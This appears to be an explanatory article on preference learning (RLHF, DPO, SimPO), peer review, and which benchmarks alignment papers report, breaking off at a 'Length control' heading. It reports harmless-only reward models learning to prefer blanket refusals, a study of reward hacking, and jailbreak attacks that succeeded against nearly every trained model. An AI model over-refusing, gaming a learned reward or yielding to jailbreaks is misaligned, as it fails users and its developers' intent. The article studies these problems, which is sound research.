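# Peer review and the use of chatbot leaderboards in alignment research

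## What is preference learning, and how are papers on it judged?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on judgements about which of two answers is better. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This doesn't ensure that it will follow instructions or decline dangerous ones, so developers then use comparisons between answers to push its behaviour towards what people want. Preference learning is a standard tool in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) calls one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant framework for aligning language models.

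A paper that proposes a new preference-learning method has to show that the method works. Many papers mainly report how often a judge prefers the new model's answers to another chatbot's, and less often test whether the model has become safer. Peer review could be the reason, if reviewers at the large conferences ask for the popular helpfulness and capability tests and authors run them. To assess that explanation, readers need to know how the training works and what happens to a paper after submission.

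### Learning from pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the better answer. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes an example in which a user asks for a senator's home address. One answer supplies an address and the other declines. The answer with the address scores higher on helpfulness (9.63 against −0.46), but the refusal scores higher on harmlessness (15.13 against −30.25). The label therefore depends on whether the labeller is asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

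*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how Anthropic collected its pairs. A crowdworker saw a prompt with two model-written responses and marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. Anthropic gathered the two kinds of data separately. For harmlessness, it asked workers to "red team" the model, meaning to write prompts likely to draw out harmful responses. Models trained on both sets of pairs were significantly more harmless than models trained on the helpfulness pairs alone. The same procedure can therefore produce a more careful model or just a more obliging one, depending on the pairs, so preference learning is not a safety method in itself.

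To learn from pairs, a method needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a number called its reward, *r*, and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to the logistic function σ of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A pair therefore carries information about which answer is better, but not about whether either is acceptable. Some pairs carry very little information even about which is better. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning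 for Multi-Objective Alignment* includes pairs of two bare refusals, where neither label can teach a model to be both helpful and safe.

### RLHF and DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual RLHF procedure in three steps.

1. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good answers.
2. They sample pairs of answers from that model and ask people to choose between them. They then fit a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the preferred answers score higher under the Bradley–Terry rule.
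3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model produced in step 1. Without the penalty, the language model could get high scores for kinds of answer on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

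RLHF is complicated and often unstable to run. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the fact that the problem in step 3 has an exact solution on paper: the best model takes the original model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that formula around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

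$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $s(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. It stands in for the reward and comes from the model's own probabilities.
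- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from step 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls drift. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
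- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF that, because only the gap counts, even the preferred answer's probability can fall during training, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster.

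Lambert's account also helps explain why there are so many papers to judge. DPO came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and research on it surged after people found workable settings that autumn. Lambert describes a "zoo" of variants, each of which changes the loss, often by a single line, to fix some limitation. He says the excitement has since moved to reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. A one-line change to a formula is hard to assess by reading it, so readers would want to see the resulting model beat earlier ones on a test that everybody uses even if conferences had no reviewers.

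### Three kinds of test

The tests that a preference-learning paper can report fall roughly into three groups.

- Chat benchmarks score open-ended answers. In AlpacaEval 2, for instance, a second language model acts as judge and chooses between the new model's answer and a reference model's answer to the same prompt. The share of prompts that the new model wins is its win rate.
- Capability benchmarks have known correct answers. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a common one.
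- Safety evaluations look for unwanted behaviour. XSTest mixes requests that a model should refuse with requests that it should answer, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

Results in one group need not carry over to another, as the example of the senator's address shows. A judge who cares only about helpfulness prefers the answer that includes the address by about 10 points. A model trained on many such labels would learn to give out addresses. Its developers could truthfully report that it had become more helpful, but a reader who saw only the helpfulness score would not learn that it had become less safe.

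Researchers have known about this conflict since the method's early days. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained for both goals and included an analysis of "competing objectives". Tanwar and Atanasova measured the conflict directly by training 54 reward models on Anthropic's public data, some on the helpfulness pairs, some on the harmlessness pairs and some on both. They then checked how often each kind scored the best of several prewritten answers highest. On the hard AlpacaEval comparisons, the helpful-only models were right 96% of the time and the harmless-only ones 16%. The harmless-only models had in effect learned to prefer refusals, since they were right on 99% of the XSTest items that called for a refusal but only 6% of those that called for an answer.

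Training on both sets did not solve the problem. Tanwar and Atanasova measured how many of the items that at least one single-purpose reward model got right were also right under the mixed model. The figure was 96% for the hard AlpacaEval items but only 33% for Do Not Answer, a safety test. A mixed reward model can thus look almost undamaged on a chat test despite a large loss on a safety test. The loss varied between safety tests, however, and the mixed model kept 86% on the XSTest items that call for refusal.

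These were small, old-fashioned models (from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families) that scored answers rather than writing them, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to a current chatbot. Helpfulness and safety also don't always conflict. On test sets built to catch answers that only look helpful, the harmless-only reward models did much better than the helpful-only ones, at 64–74% against 21–41% on four adversarial sets from a benchmark called LLMBar. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* also includes a milder case, a request about phishing, in which a refusal that offers legitimate guidance scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal and only 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. Good training data can make the trade-off much less severe than the senator example suggests, but a developer has to test for safety to find out whether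 it has.

### How a paper gets through review

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Three of the largest are ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Conferences in language processing share a reviewing service, ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics) Rolling Review.

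The organisers of ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four per reviewer. They accepted 5,355 papers and gave the acceptance rate as 27.4%. That rate is a share of all valid submissions, including papers that authors withdrew or organisers turned away before a decision. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, 39% were accepted.

The sequence is similar everywhere. Authors submit a paper without their names on it. Several anonymous reviewers each write an assessment and give scores. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and replies, writes a summary called a meta-review, and makes or recommends a decision.

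The venues differ in what authors can do after reading the reviews, which matters if a reviewer has asked for another benchmark. ICLR released the reviews for its 2027 conference on October 29, 2026 and gave authors until November 11 to reply and upload a revised paper, with decisions due on December 9. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide allows reviewers to ask for extra experiments of limited scope. At NeurIPS 2026, area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors reply, telling them what could change the outcome. Authors may then report new results in their replies but may not submit a revised paper. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML give an overall score from 1 to 6, and the forms at both list "limited evaluation" as an example of what might keep a paper at 4, a borderline or weak accept.

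ACL Rolling Review separates reviewing from acceptance. According to its *Peer review process participants*, each submission receives at least three reviews and an area chair's meta-review. The authors then submit the paper and these reviews to a conference, whose own committee decides whether to accept it. Each cycle lasts two months, according to the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*. Authors who dislike the result can revise the paper and enter a later cycle.

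Outsiders can check what reviewers asked for only where the venue publishes the reviews:

| Venue | What authors can do after the reviews | Reviews open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Reply and revise the paper | All papers: accepted, rejected and withdrawn |
| NeurIPS | Reply, with new results if they wish, but no revised paper | Accepted papers, and rejected ones whose authors opt in |
| ICML | Reply in two short rounds, with a reviewer's follow-up between them | Accepted papers, and rejected ones whose authors opt in |
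| ACL Rolling Review | Reply, then revise and resubmit in a later cycle | None by default |

ICML began publishing reviews only in 2025. For 2026 it added the originally submitted version of each accepted paper, so readers can compare the paper before and after review. ACL Rolling Review lets participants donate their review data for research. According to its *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026), donated data may become public after acceptance, or two years after submission if no venue accepted the paper.

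This makes ICLR the best place to study the question. If reviewers turn down papers for lacking a popular benchmark, the evidence is in the reviews of rejected papers, and at NeurIPS and ICML those mostly stay hidden unless the authors choose to release them. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, however, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform, OpenReview, and released the names of authors and reviewers. The organisers responded by resetting every score to its value before the authors replied, so we can't tell from the final scores whether adding an experiment changed a reviewer's mind.

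### The claim in four links

The idea that peer review pushes preference-learning research towards chatbot leaderboards is really a chain of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Reviewers ask for standard benchmarks. Published reviews can settle this fairly directly: one can count the requests for chat and capability benchmarks and set them against the requests for safety evaluations.
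2. Authors respond by choosing those tests. Comparing a paper before and after review catches some of this. It misses authors who expect the request and run the benchmark before they submit.
3. Researchers then select methods for doing well on those tests. If so, the methods that get accepted and reused should be the ones with high scores, even where other evidence favours a rival.
4. Safety evaluation loses its place as a result. The last three words are the hard part. Authors might leave out safety tests because the tests cost money, or because they never set out to make a model safer, and in either case they would leave them out whatever reviewers asked for.

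Someone who gives each of the four links a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. Even if one link is false, the worry could still be right but have a different cause. For example, authors might run AlpacaEval 2 without any prompting from reviewers. Leaderboards could then still crowd out safety testing, but changing the review process would do little about it.

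## Which tests do preference-learning papers report?

In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising Reddit posts, and answering users in dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They used none of the chat benchmarks, which are broader. About a year later, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench had become the usual tests, and papers from late 2026 still report at least some of them.

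### What the DPO paper measured

In the film-review task, a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure both a model's reward and its drift from the reference model. For the same drift, DPO achieved more reward than PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF normally uses.

Rafailov and colleagues had no ground-truth measure of quality for summaries and dialogues, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. It preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. They also checked GPT-4's judgments against people's. In one comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with a prompt that also mentioned concision. They mentioned concision because GPT-4 tended to favour longer,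 more repetitive summaries with the simple prompt.

The dialogue task came closest to a safety test. Its 170,000 training dialogues included labels for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But GPT-4 judged the new answers for helpfulness, and the main experiments had no separate measure of harm, so nobody reported whether training had made the model more harmless.

### Zephyr and the UltraFeedback data

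Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, turned DPO into a training method that other groups could copy. In *Zephyr*, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 chatbot-written conversations from UltraChat. They then applied DPO using a preference dataset called UltraFeedback. Nobody had to label anything by hand, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

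The resulting model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF. Tunstall and colleagues also reported results on the first version of AlpacaEval and on four multiple-choice tests. They used the multiple-choice tests to check that training had not damaged the model's reasoning or truthfulness.

According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), UltraFeedback's makers collected 255,864 answers, four to each instruction, from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. For each instruction, Tunstall and colleagues paired the answer that had the highest average rating with one of the other three, picked at random. Such pairs may contain some refusals, but they weren't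 designed to teach a model when to refuse.

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether their model produced harmful outputs or illegal advice. They left that for future work, partly because suitable synthetic data would be harder to curate.

The dataset spread because it worked. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on this data predicted human preferences more accurately than other open-source reward models, by over 6.3 percentage points on average. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found it the best overall of the preference datasets it compared. A group that wanted a better chatbot would have chosen it without any pressure from reviewers.

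Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, described the next step in *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter. His team at the Allen Institute for AI copied Zephyr's DPO settings directly for the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 2, and the first run succeeded. He also warned that GPT-4 had both rated the training answers and judged the finished models, which he called "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". He added that UltraFeedback's prompts included some questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

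### SimPO sets the pattern

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, put these pieces into a large comparison. SimPO is one of the DPO variants that change the loss by about a line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad \text{where now } s(y) = \beta \, \dfrac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. The other symbols mean the same as in DPO, except that β now only scales the scores. SimPO needs no reference model, because it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Dividing by length also stops the loss from favouring long answers just for having more tokens.

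Meng and colleagues trained two model families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each from two starting points. For the "Base" set-ups, they followed Zephyr's recipe, training on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" set-ups, they started from models that the developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They used those models to generate five new answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, then used a small reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair.

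They then compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods. AlpacaEval 2 supplied 805 questions, Arena-Hard 500 and MT-Bench 80. The first two give win rates against a version of GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives a grade from 1 to 10. The changes from DPO to SimPO were as follows:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 15.1 → 21.5 | 10.4 → 16.6 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
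| Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 | 16.3 → 21.0 | 6.3 → 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 18.2 → 22.0 | 15.9 → 23.4 | 6.5 → 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 | 32.6 → 33.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 |

The headline gains of "up to 6.4 points" on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard come from different models. MT-Bench barely separated the methods, and Meng and colleagues thought its small differences might be random. They also had some evidence from real users' votes on Chatbot Arena, where a version of Google's Gemma 2 that they trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place.

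The SimPO paper's main text covers chat evaluations, and an appendix reports six capability benchmarks. Training Llama-3-8B Instruct with SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%, but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 68.7% to 50.7%. DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy by about the same amount.

The paper has no comparable check for harmful behaviour. Meng and colleagues wrote that SimPO "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty aspects" and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness. They saw some potential for safety in SimPO's TruthfulQA scores, which rose from 45.3 to 59.5 on Llama-3-8B Base. This is weak evidence of safety, because a model can answer factual questions truthfully and still help with a crime. If their copy of UltraFeedback still contained the TruthfulQA questions that Lambert had noticed, part of the gain could also come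 from training on them.

### Copying the set-up

Meng and colleagues encouraged other researchers to adopt their four set-ups to make comparisons fairer, and many did. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) uses the preference data that Meng and colleagues released, and *ConfPO* (2025) uses the same model families and set-ups. In *IRPO* (2026), Jang, Kim and colleagues copied the training settings "for a fair comparison" and said they tested on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard because earlier papers had. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also follows SimPO's evaluation set-up.

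Papers can copy earlier scores as well as earlier tests. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, compared their method with DPO and two variants on Llama-3-8B Base. Their baseline scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard match those in the SimPO paper to the decimal place, so they probably reused either the scores or the trained models. This saves a small group a lot of computing time, but it also gives the group a reason to keep the same tests, since a new test would mean running every old method again.

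Papers that share a set-up still get different results. In Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B Base experiment, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) found a lead of 1.9 points in a similar experiment, but found DPO ahead by 1.0 with the Instruct model. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) found SimPO ahead by 0.5 points on Llama-3-8B and behind by 0.4 on Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba. Jang and colleagues, who used Meng's data, reproduced SimPO's lead on the Instruct model, at 4.5 points.

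Tuning is one likely reason. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little, and found that many DPO variants had no advantage over DPO after careful tuning. Papers that use SimPO as a baseline may also have tuned it too little.

Papers also report different tests under the same name:

- *RS-DPO* (2024), which came out before SimPO, uses 300 of AlpacaEval's questions.
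- *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the first 200 to save money on the judge. That roughly doubles the sampling error compared with all 805.
- *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) replaces GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o, both as judge and as the model to beat on AlpacaEval 2.
- Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, kept GPT-4 Turbo as the model to beat but had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

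Readers can compare methods within one of these papers, but they can learn little about which method is better by comparing a 25% in one paper with a 22% in another.

### Sixteen papers compared

The table below is an illustrative sample containing the DPO, Zephyr and SimPO papers, plus later papers that propose a preference-learning method and report at least one chat benchmark. Most came from searches for "AlpacaEval", "MT-Bench" or "UltraFeedback", so the sample can't be used to estimate how common those tests are across the field. A survey that counted them would be better evidence, but a brief search found none. The sample is more useful for seeing what else papers report alongside the chat benchmarks.

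The table also includes *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a loss with no settings to tune, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). "All three" means AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. A dash means the entry is unconfirmed, which is a weaker claim than "none". Where the venue is unconfirmed, the table gives only the year.

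| Method and paper | Year and venue | Preference data | Chat benchmarks | Capability benchmarks | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | 2023, NeurIPS | Film reviews, Reddit summaries, Anthropic dialogues | None | None in main experiments | None in main experiments |
| Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues | 2023 | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | Four multiple-choice tests | None |
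| *RS-DPO* | 2024 | – | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | – | – |
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | 2024, NeurIPS | UltraFeedback | All three | Six, including GSM8K | None |
| *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* | 2024 | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | – | – |
| TR-DPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 2025, ICLR | UltraFeedback, Reddit summaries, Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | MixEval, a mixture of many tests | Jailbreak attacks |
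| POWER-DL, Rashidinejad and Tian | 2025, ICLR | UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 | All three | Eight, including GSM8K | None in main experiments |
| SimPER, Xiao and colleagues | 2025, ICLR | – | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | Ten | – |
| *ConfPO* | 2025 | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | – | – |
| *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* | 2025 | – | All three | – | – |
| AAO, Li and colleagues | 2025, EMNLP | UltraFeedback; Anthropic dialogues for the safety test | All three | None | Harmful requests |
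| IRPO, Jang and colleagues | 2026, Findings of EACL | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Five, including mathematics and code | None in main experiments |
| *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* | 2026 | – | All three | – | – |
| *ξ-DPO* | 2026 | – | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | Database queries | – |
| *PLC-DPO* | 2026 | – | AlpacaEval 1 and 2, MT-Bench, Vicuna | – | Unclear: mixed Anthropic dialogues |
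| LSC-DPO, Qu and colleagues | 2026 | UltraFeedback, Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | In an appendix | Win rate on harmlessness prompts |

EMNLP and EACL are conferences in language processing. The counts by year are below. Because of the dashes, the last two columns give minimums.

| Year | Papers | At least one chat benchmark | Capability benchmarks | Separate safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
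| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

The search terms guarantee a high count for chat benchmarks, so we can't draw conclusions from it. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. At least eight of these papers check whether training has harmed knowledge, reasoning or other skills with definite answers, but only two are known to have a separate test of harmful behaviour. Some of the unconfirmed papers may have one in an appendix. But even among the eight papers whose safety entry is neither a dash nor unclear, five have no safety test in their main experiments and one has only a win rate.

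The training data follows the same pattern. Of the ten papers with a confirmed entry for data, nine use UltraFeedback. The exception is the DPO paper, which came out before UltraFeedback did. UltraFeedback's ratings don't cover harmlessness, so when authors switched to it from Anthropic's dialogues, a safety test became a test of something they hadn't tried to improve.

### The papers that did test safety

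Li and colleagues noticed that the two answers in a pair often share many words, which pull the model in opposite directions during training. Their method, Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO), gives those words less weight. To test safety, they gave their models harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and used Llama Guard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to check the answers. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless answers was 83.1% with DPO and 91.3% with AAO. On the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the share was already 99.1% with DPO and rose to 99.7% with AAO.

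This test does measure safety, but it has two limits. Li and colleagues trained separate models for it, using Anthropic's dialogues. The models with the high AlpacaEval 2 scores were trained on UltraFeedback, and the published results don't show how those models respond to harmful requests. Also, a model that refused every request would score 100% on this test but fail XSTest.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their method, TR-DPO, against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. TR-DPO updates the reference model during training instead of keeping it frozen. On Llama-3-8B Base, its best version raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. They ran two automated attacks on models trained with the settings that had done best on AlpacaEval 2. One attack succeeded every time against every method. In the other, the single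 best template worked on 97% of questions for DPO and 98–99% for TR-DPO. They concluded that resistance to jailbreaks is a separate problem from the one they had worked on. The finding is useful, but every method failed so badly that the results can't show which is safer. In a smaller check, they also had answers to 150 provocative prompts scored for harmlessness and other qualities.

Qu and colleagues trained on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data and reported a win rate of about 79% on it, with GPT-4 as judge. A win rate is relative, so it can rise while the model still complies with many harmful requests. *PLC-DPO* includes 805 examples from the same Anthropic collection, but a single score on them would mix helpfulness and harmlessness.

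The POWER-DL paper is the most surprising row in the table because Rashidinejad and Tian studied a classic safety problem, reward hacking, in which a model does well on an imperfect learned reward but badly by the standard its developers care about. They proved that DPO, SimPO and several other methods can fail in this way when the preference data covers some answers too thinly. As evidence that POWER-DL helps in practice, they report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, with steady or better capability scores. These are reasonable tests for the version of the problem they studied, where errors come from sparse data and show up as worse answers, but they wouldn't reveal a model that had learned to exploit the judge.

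### Have the 2026 papers moved to mathematics and code?

All five papers from 2026 still use chat benchmarks, and three of them add tests with checkable answers. Jang and colleagues used five such tests, covering knowledge, mathematics, code and logic puzzles, to see how much ability the model had lost through their training. *ξ-DPO* adds a task in which the model turns a question into a database query, to support its rule for choosing one of the method's settings. Qu and colleagues put their capability tests in an appendix. All three papers use the checkable tests to support claims based mainly on win rates.

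Because the sample came from searches for chat benchmarks, it would miss researchers who have dropped them altogether. Lambert's remark that the excitement has moved to reinforcement learning suggests there are many such researchers. Quite possibly, people who still write DPO variants have kept the old tests while others have moved to mathematics and code.

Papers also disagree on tests with checkable answers. Meng and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3-8B Base from 46.3% to 38.7%. Gorbatovski and colleagues followed nearly the same recipe, took their GSM8K questions from MixEval, and found a rise from 55.2% to 78.0%. Meng and colleagues had suggested that a mismatch in chat formatting might explain some of the losses they saw, which would mean that part of the drop came from how they asked the questions and not from a decline in the model's mathematical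 ability.

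## What does a chatbot win rate measure?

A win rate depends on the prompts, the reference answers, the judge and the judge's instructions. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench differ on all four, and Chatbot Arena replaces the LLM judge with members of the public.

### From prompts to a score

According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 come from five older collections, including Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the scoring, which goes as follows:

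1. The new model answers a prompt. The reference is an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, which the benchmark's makers generated in advance.
2. The software puts the two answers in random order and asks GPT-4 Turbo which is better. The reference model is therefore also the judge.
3. The judge replies with a single token, and the software reads off the probability that the judge gave to each possible reply. If the judge puts 70% on the new model's answer, the prompt counts as 0.7 of a win.
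4. The average over all 805 prompts, times 100, is the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo would score exactly 50% against itself.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. The researchers dropped topics with low average scores and prompts that met fewer than six criteria. For the final 500 prompts, they took two from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

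The Arena-Hard judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the new model's answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". It judges each prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate, and heavy losses lower this rate more than narrow ones. The instruction tells the judge to look for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, and defines a helpful answer as one that responds correctly or follows the user's instructions. It doesn't mention harm, so a judge that followed it literally would mark a model down for declining a dangerous request.

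MT-Bench grades each model's replies on their own instead of comparing them with another model's. The benchmark, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades. The grading instruction lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider.

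| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, mostly simple | 500, mostly technical | 80, each with a follow-up |
| Reference answer | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 | None, except worked solutions for some questions |
| Judge's output | Probability that the new answer is better | One of five verdicts, in both orders | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Score | Average probability | Win rate from a Bradley–Terry model | Average grade |
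| Cost per model | About $10 | About $20 | About $10 |

The same model can rank very differently on these tests. Meng and colleagues' SimPO version of Llama-3-8B Instruct scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 after length control, while Dubois and colleagues list Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, at 40.4%. On Arena-Hard, the SimPO model scored 33.8%, and Li, Chiang and colleagues list Opus at 60.4%. Training on preference pairs probably raised the SimPO model's AlpacaEval 2 score much more than the quality of its answers, since a model with 8 billion parameters had almost certainly not overtaken Opus in general.

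### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) doesn't rank chatbots by their plain average of wins, because that would overrate a chatbot that had mostly met weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF also uses for preference pairs, but rates each chatbot rather than each answer. The software finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. It gives less weight to votes on pairs that the website shows often, so that those pairs don't dominate. The leaderboard rescales the ratings to look like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means an expected win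 rate of about 64%.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues gave 160 of the comparisons to graduate students, who looked up facts before choosing. The students agreed with the public's votes 73–83% of the time and with one another 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. They also expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may not resemble those in professional use.

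### Length control

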